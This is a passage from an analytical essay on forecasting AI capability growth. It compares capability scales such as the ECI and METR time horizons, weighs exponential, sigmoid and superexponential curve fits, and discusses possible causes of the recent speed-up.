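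Chess strength can also look exponential or linear, depending on the scale. A comment on *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* compares a player's strength to a number of tickets in a hat, where the owner of the ticket drawn wins the game. If each of five players beats the next weaker one three times out of four, they hold 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 tickets, which is exponential growth. Elo ratings are logarithms of such numbers, so the same players' ratings rise linearly, by about 190 points at each step.

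### Converting ECI points into hours

When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it estimated that five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. The conversion works for both the 50% and the 80% horizon as long as the steepness of METR's fitted curves stays the same, because the two horizons then double together. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months using Epoch's five points per doubling, or every 3.4 months using the table's four. METR's November 2026 estimate of 3.6 months lies between these two figures.

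Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to the relationship. In their units, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability C of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65, it is

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The time horizon doubles every 0.19 units, or about 4.5 ECI points. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to a random 60% of the models in METR's data and tested it on the rest. It accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with 75% for scores on GPQA Diamond and a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

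They then used it to forecast that growth of 0.55 units a year would bring the best models to about 4.4 units by October 2028. They convert this into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. These appear to be calendar weeks of 168 hours, since the formula gives about 1,900 hours at 4.4 units and 2,800 at 4.5. If so, 17 weeks is about 17 months of full-time work.

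An error of 0.1 units, which rounding alone could cause, changes the time horizon by 45%. The interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks corresponds to about 4.0 to 4.7 units, so the forecast looks precise on the unit scale but very vague in weeks. The forecast has held up so far. Extending the line back from October 2028 gives about 14 hours for May 2026, when METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more.

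### Order, equal units and a true zero

Someone who dips a hand into several bowls of water can rank them from coldest to hottest. This is an ordinal scale, which gives only the order. Celsius is an interval scale, on which every degree is the same size. Warming from 20 to 30 degrees is half as large a change as warming from 100 to 120, and it is still half as large after converting to Fahrenheit. But water at 2 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as water at 1 degree, because zero Celsius is just the freezing point of water. Ratios between temperatures require a true zero, which the Kelvin scale has.

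A forecaster needs only an ordinal scale, one that ranks models, to say that one AI model is better than another. Claims that "progress is slowing" or "this was a big leap" require equal units, and claims that growth is "exponential" or that a model is "twice as capable" also require a true zero. If the scale gives only the order, anyone can stretch one part of it and compress another, turning a straight line into one that curves upward or levels off without changing any model's rank.

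Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units. A score has to reflect some underlying ability, and that ability has to reflect what people care about. Even when these links are loose, scores can still rank ability. A student who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at maths than one who gets four, but we can't conclude that the first student is 50% better. For some uses, such as an autopilot, almost all the value may come from eliminating the last fraction of a percent of failures, while for scientific breakthroughs even a low success rate could be transformative.

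Epoch AI treats changes in the slope of the ECI as signs of faster or slower progress. Lewis objects that the index's units come from the S-curve Epoch AI chose to relate ability to scores. That choice matters little by itself, since Ho and colleagues got an equally good fit with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and replacing each model's ECI with its rank produces a similar chart. The more serious problem is the assumption that the curve has the same shape for every benchmark, apart from being shifted or stretched, because without it the data determine only the order of the models.

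Ho and colleagues, who built the scale, were surprised by their estimate that GPT-5 may have improved on GPT-4 by twice as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Many people had found the later advance less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases in between made GPT-5 seem like a smaller advance, or that sparse data made the estimates for older models unreliable. Lewis thinks there was never a reason to expect the scale's units to match people's impressions.

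### Does the time horizon escape the problem?

The time horizon has a true zero and a familiar unit. Lizka Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier version of the argument, treats the time horizon as a more natural measure than the percentage of tasks solved.

Lewis accepts that the time horizon has grown exponentially but suggests this may be because the time a person needs seems to rise exponentially with a task's difficulty. A mathematics PhD student might take an hour to answer an exam question that would take most people weeks with a textbook, yet few would call the student hundreds of times as capable. If time and difficulty are related in this way, steady gains in AI ability would produce exponential growth in time horizons.

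Lewis finds it odd to treat capability as proportional to the time horizon. If it were, going from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have been a greater advance than everything from the start of computing to Opus 4.5. Lewis concedes that this example may be unfair, because Opus 4.6 was above the trend and its horizon is very uncertain. But any quantity that doubles every six months gains more in the latest seven months than in its whole previous history.

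The example shows that few people mean "length of task" when they say "capability", but its oddity doesn't refute exponential growth. Training compute has the same property, and nobody finds that absurd, because operations can be counted.

Whether the horizon grows linearly or exponentially in hours can be tested. A straight line through the horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 reaches 167 hours, a month of full-time work, in 2040 on an ordinary axis and in spring 2027 on a logarithmic one. Extended backward, the line on the ordinary axis hits zero in January 2025, but GPT-4 already had a horizon of 4 minutes in 2023. The older models therefore rule out the straight line in hours, but they don't show whether an hour of task length is the right unit for capability.

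### Claims that depend on the axis

Vaintrob accepts loose rankings of models and records of when a model first did a particular task. She rejects most claims based on the shape of a curve, including "progress is slowing", "that was a major jump" and "we're more than halfway to superhuman coding". If a model gains 20 percentage points on FrontierMath, which has 300 problems, it may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have acquired one skill that 60 similar problems required.

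Different measures can rank models differently when the models are close in capability. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are level on the ECI, but on METR's first suite, Opus 4.5's time horizon was more than twice GPT-5's. But no plausible measure would rank GPT-4 above either of them.

*Large language models are not improving exponentially* disputes the exponential curves that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, drew through scores on four benchmarks. One of the curves was due to pass 100% around 21 April 2026. The essay argues from the look of the graphs that S-shaped curves would fit the points better, and takes this as evidence that improvement is slowing. It is right that the exponentials could not continue, but percentage scores flatten near 100% even when progress is steady.

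One reader replying to Lewis's essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argued that the two charts show the same thing in different units. Lewis agrees but doubts that either unit measures capability. Another reader questioned the comparison with temperature, because thermometers based on different physical effects agree only at the points where their makers calibrate them to match, and one degree of cooling is much harder to achieve near absolute zero than at room temperature. In this reader's view, even a flawed scale is useful if it predicts outcomes that people need to know about and researchers keep checking that it does.

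A third commenter wrote that practically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with Lewis, and liked Lewis's suggestion of using economic measures such as revenue. Money has equal units and a true zero, but that doesn't make a revenue trend safe to extend. The commenter added that if the current trend continued, Anthropic would earn as much as the rest of the world economy in about three years.

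A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* prefers the ECI because it draws on more varied data, and argues that if AI progress is linear, the ECI is more likely to show it than the logarithm of the time horizon. The variety is an advantage, but nobody can establish that progress is linear without first choosing a scale.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Equal distances on METR's logarithmic axis may not represent equal gains even on METR's own tasks. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in their October 2026 reanalysis of METR's results. Their baseline was METR's logistic curve with the same steepness for every AI system, which assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs makes a task harder by the same amount. They replaced that assumption with a spline, a curve made of smoothly joined pieces. They used the same spline for all 26 systems and let it bend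 to fit the data, as long as longer tasks never became easier.

The fitted spline rises in a nearly straight line over most of the range but is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of human time adds 0.6 logits of difficulty outside the flat stretch and 0.1 inside it. To go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, an AI system needs only 0.3 logits of extra ability, enough to raise its success rate on a given task from 50% to 58%. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, the same distance on METR's chart, takes 2 logits, enough to raise the success rate from 50% to 88%.

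Nguyen and Fithian also fitted a fuller model, which estimates a separate difficulty for each task and accounts for similarities between related tasks and for how often repeated attempts have the same result. In 83% of cases, an AI system passed or failed a task on every attempt, whereas the baseline model implies about 60%. Extra attempts at the same task therefore provide less information than the baseline implies.

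To check the predictions, they divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the models to four and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this for each group. Both new models beat the baseline on all 12 measures of accuracy. For most individual AI systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence comes mainly from the combined results. The improvement was largest for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

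The study therefore changes the middle of METR's chart much more than its recent end. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. None of their models uses release dates, so they observe the steady rise over time rather than assume it.

Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's chart with the ability scores from their fuller model, which are not in units of time. After rescaling, the scores matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the model's own time horizons did. So METR's line may track general ability on these tasks better than it tracks the human time at which success falls to 50%. They warn that the spline could become flat or steep again beyond 30 hours, where the suite has no tasks. Reaching a one-month horizon might then require a much smaller or larger advance than the same distance on the chart represents today.

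### Forecasts that do not need a common unit

A forecaster can check whether a conclusion holds on several scales. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* uses the ECI for this check, because the recent speed-up in time horizons might come from METR's choice of tasks.

In the first table, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger in hours than the gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, but smaller in doublings and in ECI points, so "the biggest leap yet" depends on the scale. The earlier gain took nine months and the later one about ten weeks, so the monthly rate of improvement at least doubled on all three scales, although two releases are too few to establish a trend.

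Agreement between two scales is weaker evidence if they share a fault. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in the ECI in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons that October, and describes the two as consistent. Lewis suspects that the tests produced both accelerations. Many new benchmarks from 2024 onward involved mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. Lewis estimates that these benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do.

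METR's suite also combines two kinds of task, single-step tasks and longer ones. The best models began to improve faster after passing about 25% of the tasks, which is roughly where the longer ones begin. Small differences in reliability matter more on long tasks. Raising a model's success rate on each step from 95% to 98% raises its success rate on a 20-step task from 36% to 67%. Steady progress could therefore look like a speed-up when models reach the longer tasks. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because progress could really have accelerated at the same time as the benchmarks became more sensitive.

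The other option is to forecast a concrete task and a date. A forecaster might predict that by the end of 2028 a public model will rebuild a named program from its specification, without help, in at least four out of five attempts and for less than a stated cost. That prediction will be true or false whatever scale anyone uses for capability. The choice of task still matters. A commenter on Lewis's essay, who runs a company that asks a panel how close AI is to a defined threshold, concedes that a badly chosen threshold can miss what people care about, just as a benchmark can.

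## Choosing a curve: exponential, sigmoid or faster than exponential

Forecasters who agree on a scale still have to choose a curve. An exponential, a sigmoid and a superexponential can all fit the same past data but give very different forecasts.

### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

The logistic curve has the formula

H(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where K is the ceiling, r sets the speed and t₀ is the date of the inflection point, when H is half of K. Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters. Dropping the 1 leaves

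E(t) = K × e^(r(t − t₀))

which is an ordinary exponential. Dividing the first formula by the second gives an exact relation between the two curves:

H / E = 1 − H / K

The logistic curve is below the exponential by the same percentage as it has reached of its ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling it is 1% below the exponential, at 10% it is 10% below, and at the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, it is 50% below.

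A 10% gap between an exponential and a sigmoid is too small to see on METR's chart. METR (2026) lists GPT-5 at 138 minutes on its first task suite, with a confidence interval from 68 to 281 minutes, so the true value could be half or double the estimate. Forecasters also don't know the sigmoid's ceiling (K) and growth rate (r) in advance, and adjusting them to fit the points hides the gap for longer.

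The table shows three curves for an imaginary time horizon that is 5 hours today. The exponential doubles every six months. The sigmoid has a ceiling of 20 hours. The superexponential curve's doubling time shrinks from 6.8 months at the start of the table to 5.4 months today and 4.4 months two years from now.

| Months from today | Sigmoid (hours) | Exponential (hours) | Superexponential (hours) |
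|---|---|---|---|
| −24 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| −18 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| −12 | 1.36 | 1.25 | 1.15 |
| −6 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| +12 | 12 | 20 | 26 |
| +24 | 17.5 | 80 | 156 |

Over the past two years, the sigmoid and the superexponential curve stay within 9% of the exponential. Two years from now, the exponential is 4.6 times as high as the sigmoid, and the superexponential is nearly nine times as high as the sigmoid.

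Estimating the ceiling from such data is almost hopeless. Three measurements at equal intervals are enough to determine a logistic curve. If they are 1.25, 2.5 and 5 hours, each is double the one before and the formula gives no ceiling. If the third measurement is 5% lower, at 4.75 hours, the ceiling is 25 hours, and if it is 10% lower, the ceiling is 12.5 hours. If it is 5% higher, growth is faster than exponential and no logistic curve fits.

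### METR's case for the exponential

In their original study, Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon by ordinary least squares. The line accounted for at least 96% of the variation, depending on the exact data and method. A straight line fitted to the time horizon itself matched the data poorly, as did a hyperbola.

Kwa and colleagues decided against more complicated curves because they had only 12 frontier models, and extra parameters would probably have fitted noise. They give the double exponential as an example:

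log H = a + b × e^(c(t + d))

When c is small, the right-hand side is almost a straight line, so the double exponential includes the ordinary exponential as a special case. It can therefore always fit past points at least as well, so a better fit is weak evidence that it is the right curve. They rejected the logistic curve because time horizons showed no sign of levelling off. Without such a sign, they considered it essentially impossible to predict whether or when a plateau would come.

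These are good reasons not to estimate a ceiling, but they are not evidence that there isn't one. The 96% figure is also weaker evidence for a straight line than it seems, because time horizons rose by nearly 12 doublings between GPT-2 and o3. If the models were spread evenly over that range, a line that explained 96% of the variation would still be off by a factor of 1.6 for a typical model, so the trend could bend gently in either direction. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, the long-run points looked slightly less straight.

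In their METR study, Kwa and colleagues do not expect the exponential to hold indefinitely. An AI that could do everything human experts can, at a given success rate, would have an infinite time horizon at that rate. An exponential curve is finite at every date, so if AGI is built, the time horizon will have to grow faster than exponentially at some point.

### A sigmoid through the same points

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that a slowdown fitted METR's data as well as an exponential did. They used data on 15 AI models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They got an inflection point of 6 June 2025 by fitting a logistic curve to the time horizons rather than to their logarithms.

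That date also implies a ceiling on time horizons. On METR's first suite, o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4, released in July, had one of 109 minutes. A sigmoid that reaches half its height between those releases levels off at around 200 minutes.

Ge and colleagues compared this sigmoid with METR's exponential and with three versions of a second model, which multiplies two curves. For each of the five, they averaged the squared differences between the fitted and measured time horizons. The last column shows the square root of that average, which is a typical error in minutes if the horizons are in minutes, as they are in METR's data.

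| Curve | Mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Product model with sigmoids | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Product model with splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Product model with exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The sigmoid's error is less than a tenth of the exponential's, but the sigmoid had two advantages in this comparison. Ge and colleagues chose their sigmoid to minimize this error, while METR chose its exponential to minimize errors in the logarithm. The sigmoid also has three adjustable parameters, while the exponential has two. Because a sigmoid with a high enough ceiling is practically an exponential, the best sigmoid can never do worse than the best exponential on the data used to fit them both. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the curves are not directly comparable.

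### Minutes or logarithms

Fitting a curve by minimizing squared errors in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. A 10% error is 17 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has a time horizon of 173 minutes, and half a minute for GPT-4, which has one of 5.4 minutes. After squaring, the first error counts about 1,000 times as much as the second. If a curve gave GPT-2 a time horizon of 2 minutes instead of 2 seconds, it would be 60 times too long, but this would add less to the total squared error than missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 2 minutes.

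A logistic sigmoid with a ceiling of about 200 minutes and an inflection in June 2025, drawn to pass close to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, gives GPT-4 a time horizon of a few seconds. That is a miss of about six doublings on a logarithmic axis, but it adds very little to the squared error when the error is measured in minutes.

When the curve is fitted to logarithms, a 10% error counts the same for every model. This suits METR's data better than fitting in minutes, because least squares works best when all the measurements are about equally uncertain. METR's interval runs from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and from 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5, which is roughly half to double the estimate in each case. GPT-5's uncertainty is therefore about the same as GPT-4's in logarithms, but 27 times larger in minutes.

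Taking logarithms also has a drawback, because it gives GPT-2, which METR tested only on single-step tasks, as much weight as any recent model. Points at the ends of a series have the most influence on the slope, so the oldest models help keep the slope from changing much when newer models begin to depart from the trend. A forecaster who cares mainly about the next two years might reasonably give recent models more weight, but 1,000 times more would be too much.

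### Base models and reasoning

The second model by Ge and colleagues offers a reason to expect a slowdown. They split a language model's capability into two parts, the base model and the reasoning that developers add through later training:

H = γ₁ × b(t) × (1 + γ₂ × r(t))

Here b(t) is the quality of base models released at time t and r(t) is the quality of their reasoning, which is zero for a model without reasoning training. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes. Ge and colleagues multiply the parts because reasoning adds little to a weak base model and a lot to a strong one.

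Sigmoids fitted b and r better than exponentials or splines did. The fitted curve for base models reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, about two months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The curve for reasoning was projected to reach its inflection point on 6 June 2026. On this account, progress from base models had begun to slow because larger ones cost too much, and reasoning kept the overall curve rising.

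The two analyses disagree about when growth slows. The single sigmoid had passed its inflection point by mid-2025, whereas the product of sigmoids stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened. The later date is also poorly supported. With sigmoids, the product model has six adjustable numbers for time horizons, and at most eight of the 15 AI models can help fit the reasoning part, because the other seven came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model.

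Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about what happens when several technologies multiply together and flatten one after another. They take k identical sigmoids with inflection points a distance α apart, where α is at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Before x = 0, every sigmoid is still in its early, nearly exponential phase and contributes a factor of about e^x, so the product grows like e^(kx). As each technology passes its inflection, it stops contributing and the growth rate drops by one. Between the first inflection and the last, the product is roughly

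f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

After the last inflection, f is somewhere between 1/4 and its ceiling of 1, so it can grow at most fourfold more.

With four technologies and α = 4, for example, the growth rate starts at about 4. It falls to 3 midway between the first and second inflections, to 2 and then 1 at the next two midpoints, and to 0.1 shortly after the fourth inflection. Each short stretch looks exponential, and Ge and colleagues describe the whole middle phase as continued exponential progress with a shrinking base.

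On a logarithmic axis, however, this curve bends downward throughout, because the logarithm of a sigmoid always does and adding several together doesn't change that. METR's points have bent upward since 2024, so the theorem cannot explain the recent speed-up on its own.

In the fitted model, a new technology contributes nothing at first, because of the "1 +" in the formula. It then multiplies capability as it improves, and eventually levels off. Suppose a new technology arrives every 21 months and each eventually multiplies time horizons by eight, which is three doublings. Time horizons then double every seven months on average for as long as new technologies keep arriving, and stop growing once the last one has levelled off. A chart made shortly before growth stopped would look much like one made midway through.

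This is the most useful part of the study because it ties the choice of curve to a question about research. Anyone who extends METR's line implicitly predicts that breakthroughs as large as reasoning will keep coming. Ge and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees this, and they leave it to people who know the field to judge how likely it is.

### The models released afterwards

The single sigmoid, with its ceiling of about 200 minutes (3.3 hours), failed almost immediately. The table compares METR's later measurements with a simple exponential that starts at GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes and doubles every seven months.

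| Model | Date | METR's 50% time horizon | Seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 2.9 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (added to the chart) | at least 16 hours | about 5 hours |

METR had published its figure for Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, though that model's interval was wide enough to include the sigmoid. It added Opus 4.6 eleven days after the preprint. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026) gives the study first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". The essay accepts that every exponential must flatten eventually, but not that it will flatten just when someone analyses it.

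Part of the overshoot comes from METR's change of tasks, since only the Opus 4.5 figure in the table is from the first suite. The enlarged suite raised the estimate for GPT-5, a model already in the study, from 138 minutes to 214, which put it above the sigmoid's ceiling without any new progress. Raising the ceiling by the same 55% brings it to a little over five hours. That is still less than half the estimate for Opus 4.6 and about level with the lower end of that estimate's interval, 5.3 hours. The estimate for Mythos Preview is about three times the raised ceiling.

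The product of sigmoids was also too low. It followed METR's exponential into the summer of 2026, and the later models were far above an exponential that doubles every seven months, too. The slowdown it predicted after July hasn't appeared on METR's newest tasks. In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months on those tasks.

Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos Preview was close to the existing trend on the ECI. This weakens the case for a sudden leap in the spring of 2026, but it doesn't support a sigmoid, because the ECI trend showed no plateau.

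Ge and colleagues proposed waiting for new data and seeing which curves had forecast it best. On that test, the long-run exponential beat the single sigmoid but was still about three times too low. Forecasters who relied on it also underestimated progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and Cotra had raised the estimate in case growth had sped up. By 5 March, the forecast already felt much too conservative.

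Ge and colleagues had said that they wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to offer a rigorous forecast. They were largely right about the fragility, since three months of new models were enough to show that the seven-month exponential was badly wrong, but the error was in the opposite direction from the one they had suggested.

The study later became a position paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The original title asked whether AI capabilities are increasing exponentially, and the new one is *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The abstract keeps the disclaimer about forecasting and the claim that the data do not support exponential growth, even in the short term. Of the study's claims, that one has held up worst if it means that growth was slowing. It is correct only in the sense that growth turned out to be faster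 than the old exponential.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Judging curves by how well they predict the scores of later models avoids many of the problems with the February comparison. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 for four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indices it built, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. It fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, y is the score and t is the time in years since the first observation.

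| Curve | Formula |
|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | a single line, or one with a change of slope |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + b × e^(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) |

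Epoch AI took the logarithm of METR's time horizons before fitting curves to them, so a single straight line means that the horizons, measured in hours, grow exponentially. The exponential in the table therefore means double exponential growth in hours, which METR decided not to fit.

Epoch AI fitted every curve to the early part of each series, at least four or five points, and measured how far the predictions were from the later data. It then added the next data point, fitted the curves again, and repeated this to the end of the series. For METR's time horizons, the first fit used data up to January 2024. The main score was the typical error over the six months after each cutoff, a period Epoch AI chose in advance. Epoch AI also checked other periods, from the next data point up to a year.

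A curve with an extra parameter doesn't automatically do better in this kind of test, because if it bends to fit noise in the early data, its predictions for the later data usually get worse.

Epoch AI also repeated the comparison with four versions of each dataset. One used only models that set a new record, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily values, either by carrying the best score forward or by drawing a line between one record and the next. Daily values prevent a busier release schedule from looking like faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same in all four versions.

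Progress had sped up on three measures: the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index. On these, separating reasoning models from the others gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted it best. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused on these conditions in recent training, which Epoch AI suggests as one possible explanation for the lack of acceleration. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in slope. The three measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically, and progress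 may have sped up less in other kinds of work.

Epoch AI and Ge and colleagues both treat the arrival of reasoning models as the turning point. In Epoch AI's best description, reasoning models then improve along a straight line that does not level off, while in Ge and colleagues' product of sigmoids they follow a curve that soon reaches its halfway point. Even the straight line may be too simple. According to The Indian Express, the further speed-up that METR found at Anthropic dates from October 2025, a year after the first reasoning models.

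Epoch AI's test could not show that progress follows a sigmoid, because none of the eight curves it compared has a ceiling. Only the reasoning split and the piecewise line could bend downward, and Epoch AI constrained the quadratic and the log-augmented line so that they could only speed up. The comparison is therefore good evidence about whether progress had accelerated by April 2026, but very little about whether it will later flatten.

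The reasoning split also benefited from hindsight, because Epoch AI drew up its list of curves after people had seen what reasoning models could do. A forecaster in January 2024 had no reason to draw a second line and no reasoning models to fit it to. Testing on held-out data protects against overfitting, but not against choosing a type of curve because of something that has already happened.

### Why the fast-growing curves stayed tied

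On each of the three measures that sped up, several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the best one. To decide which curves were effectively tied, Epoch AI removed one observation at a time, or a tenth of the series at a time for daily data, and compared the errors again. A curve counted as tied if it had a lower error than the overall best curve in at least 5% of these trials. If removing a single observation can change which curve is best, there is too little data to choose between them.

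A quadratic and a hyperbola can also look almost the same over a few years. Both can rise gently at first and more steeply later, and each has two or three numbers that can be adjusted to make the curves agree closely. The next table shows an example with three years of past data. The quadratic is y = (2/3)t + (4/9)t² and the hyperbola is y = 36/(6 − t) − 6, where y is the number of times the time horizon has doubled after t years.

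| Years since start | Quadratic (doublings) | Hyperbola (doublings) | Ratio between the time horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.08 |
| 3 (today) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 7.8 | 8.4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 14.4 | 30.0 | about 48,000 |
| 6 | 20.0 | infinite | infinite |

The two time horizons never differ by more than 12% in the past. Six months ahead, the distance Epoch AI used for its main score, they differ by a factor of 1.5, which is still within the uncertainty of a single METR measurement. A year ahead, the difference would be hard to miss, but a series that starts in 2023 contains few year-long periods on which to test the curves, and those periods overlap.

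So the test supports a faster rate but, as Epoch AI acknowledges, does not determine what that rate is. It also cannot show whether the rate is still increasing. Forecasters who want to predict a date several years away therefore have to choose a curve for other reasons. For example, the AI Futures Project uses a superexponential curve for time horizons partly because it expects AI to speed up AI research.

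## Why progress sped up after 2024 and whether the causes can last

When past data points fit several curves, knowing the cause of a trend can help a forecaster choose between them, because the trend should last as long as its cause does. For example, the 9.5× annual growth in language models' compute could last only until they caught up with the rest of the field. Getting the cause wrong is worse than admitting ignorance, though, because it makes the forecaster overconfident.

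Some causes raise the growth rate for as long as they operate, while others give a single boost. Suppose time horizons double every 3.5 months for two years and then go back to doubling every seven months. From then on, they are 11 times as long as they would have been without the speedup, but they grow no faster. Extending the trend from the two fast years would wrongly assume that the boost keeps recurring.

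Two speed-ups need explaining, and they may have different causes. Epoch AI compared curves and linked one speed-up to the first reasoning models, in 2024. METR found another inside Anthropic, starting in October 2025.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and training makes the steps that led to good scores more likely. With enough attempts, the model learns habits that it learns poorly from text alone, such as checking its work and trying another approach when one fails. Developers mostly use tasks that a program can check, such as solving mathematics problems with known answers and writing code that must pass tests.

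OpenAI's perplexity figures suggest that most of the gains between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from work done after pretraining. The timing of the speedup also fits this explanation.

Progress may have sped up partly because developers at first used little compute for reinforcement learning, so they could increase it quickly. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1% of a developer's training compute, and the developer increases it tenfold every six months while total training compute grows 5× a year. Reinforcement learning would take 20% of the total after one year and 89% after 18 months. From then on, it could grow only about as fast as the total. If capability gains depend on how fast reinforcement learning compute grows, they should slow at about that point.

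Some forecasters used this argument in early 2026 to predict that progress would slow again that year or the next. METR's November measurements show no sign of a slowdown yet. That counts against the prediction for 2026, but the argument could still be right if another cause kept progress fast as reinforcement learning slowed. Outsiders cannot check this because companies rarely publish how they divide their compute.

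Joel Becker (joelbkr) doubts that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration in METR's trend. If it did, he would distinguish pretraining, which improves models at almost everything, from later training, which improves them mainly at the kinds of problem a developer has paid to build tasks for. Companies chose software engineering and AI research first because gains there offered them the most value for money, and they could turn to other fields later. On this account, a trend in coding could slow while one in, say, accounting sped up.

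### Spending more to run models

A developer can also improve results without changing the model by paying for more computation each time someone uses it. The model can reason for longer or make several attempts and keep the best. If each attempt succeeds half the time and a program can recognize a correct answer, four independent attempts include at least one success 94% of the time, at four times the cost.

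Toby Ord argues that this kind of spending has been the main cause of recent gains, and asks whether the cost of agents' longer tasks is also rising exponentially. METR's chart does not show costs. The important measure is the cost per hour of human work replaced. Suppose a model completes a one-hour task for $5. If the cost doubles whenever the task length doubles, a 32-hour task costs $160, which is still $5 per human hour. If the cost quadruples instead, the same task costs $5,120, or $160 per human hour, and hiring a person may be cheaper.

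If costs follow the second pattern, part of the growth in time horizons comes from people being willing to pay more per task. Spending per task can rise quickly from a few cents to many dollars, but it cannot keep multiplying once it approaches the value of the work. The pace of growth would then depend on how quickly the price of the same performance falls.

An AI company has reason to use much more compute than its customers do, because a result that is too expensive to sell may still be worth the cost if it improves the next model. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom thezvi quotes, guesses that AI companies use roughly 10,000 times more compute on their own AI systems than members of the public do.

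### Tests that resemble training

Becker suspects that METR's tasks increasingly resemble the tasks developers train on. This is plausible because METR and the developers both need tasks that a program can easily grade. If so, the measured progress would be real but would cover a shrinking share of what people want AI to do. This boost to measured progress would also be temporary, because the resemblance can't increase once the test tasks fully match the training tasks.

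Becker gives two more possible explanations for the speed-up. Some of METR's hardest tasks, including those from RE-Bench, let the AI run the scoring program any number of times, which helps a system that can make hundreds of small changes and keep the ones that work. The bend in METR's trend line could also be luck, since the line had only about 20 effective data points. He accepts that luck becomes less plausible as new points arrive.

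Becker's colleagues Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng measured time horizons in several fields and found evidence against a speed-up confined to a few fields. AI systems were much worse at some kinds of work, such as operating a computer by looking at the screen, but their time horizons grew at very similar rates. Becker starts by assuming that writing quality and research judgement are also improving at about the pace of other trends, from a lower level. But similar growth across several test suites does not rule out his first explanation if all of them consist of work that is easy to grade.

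### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

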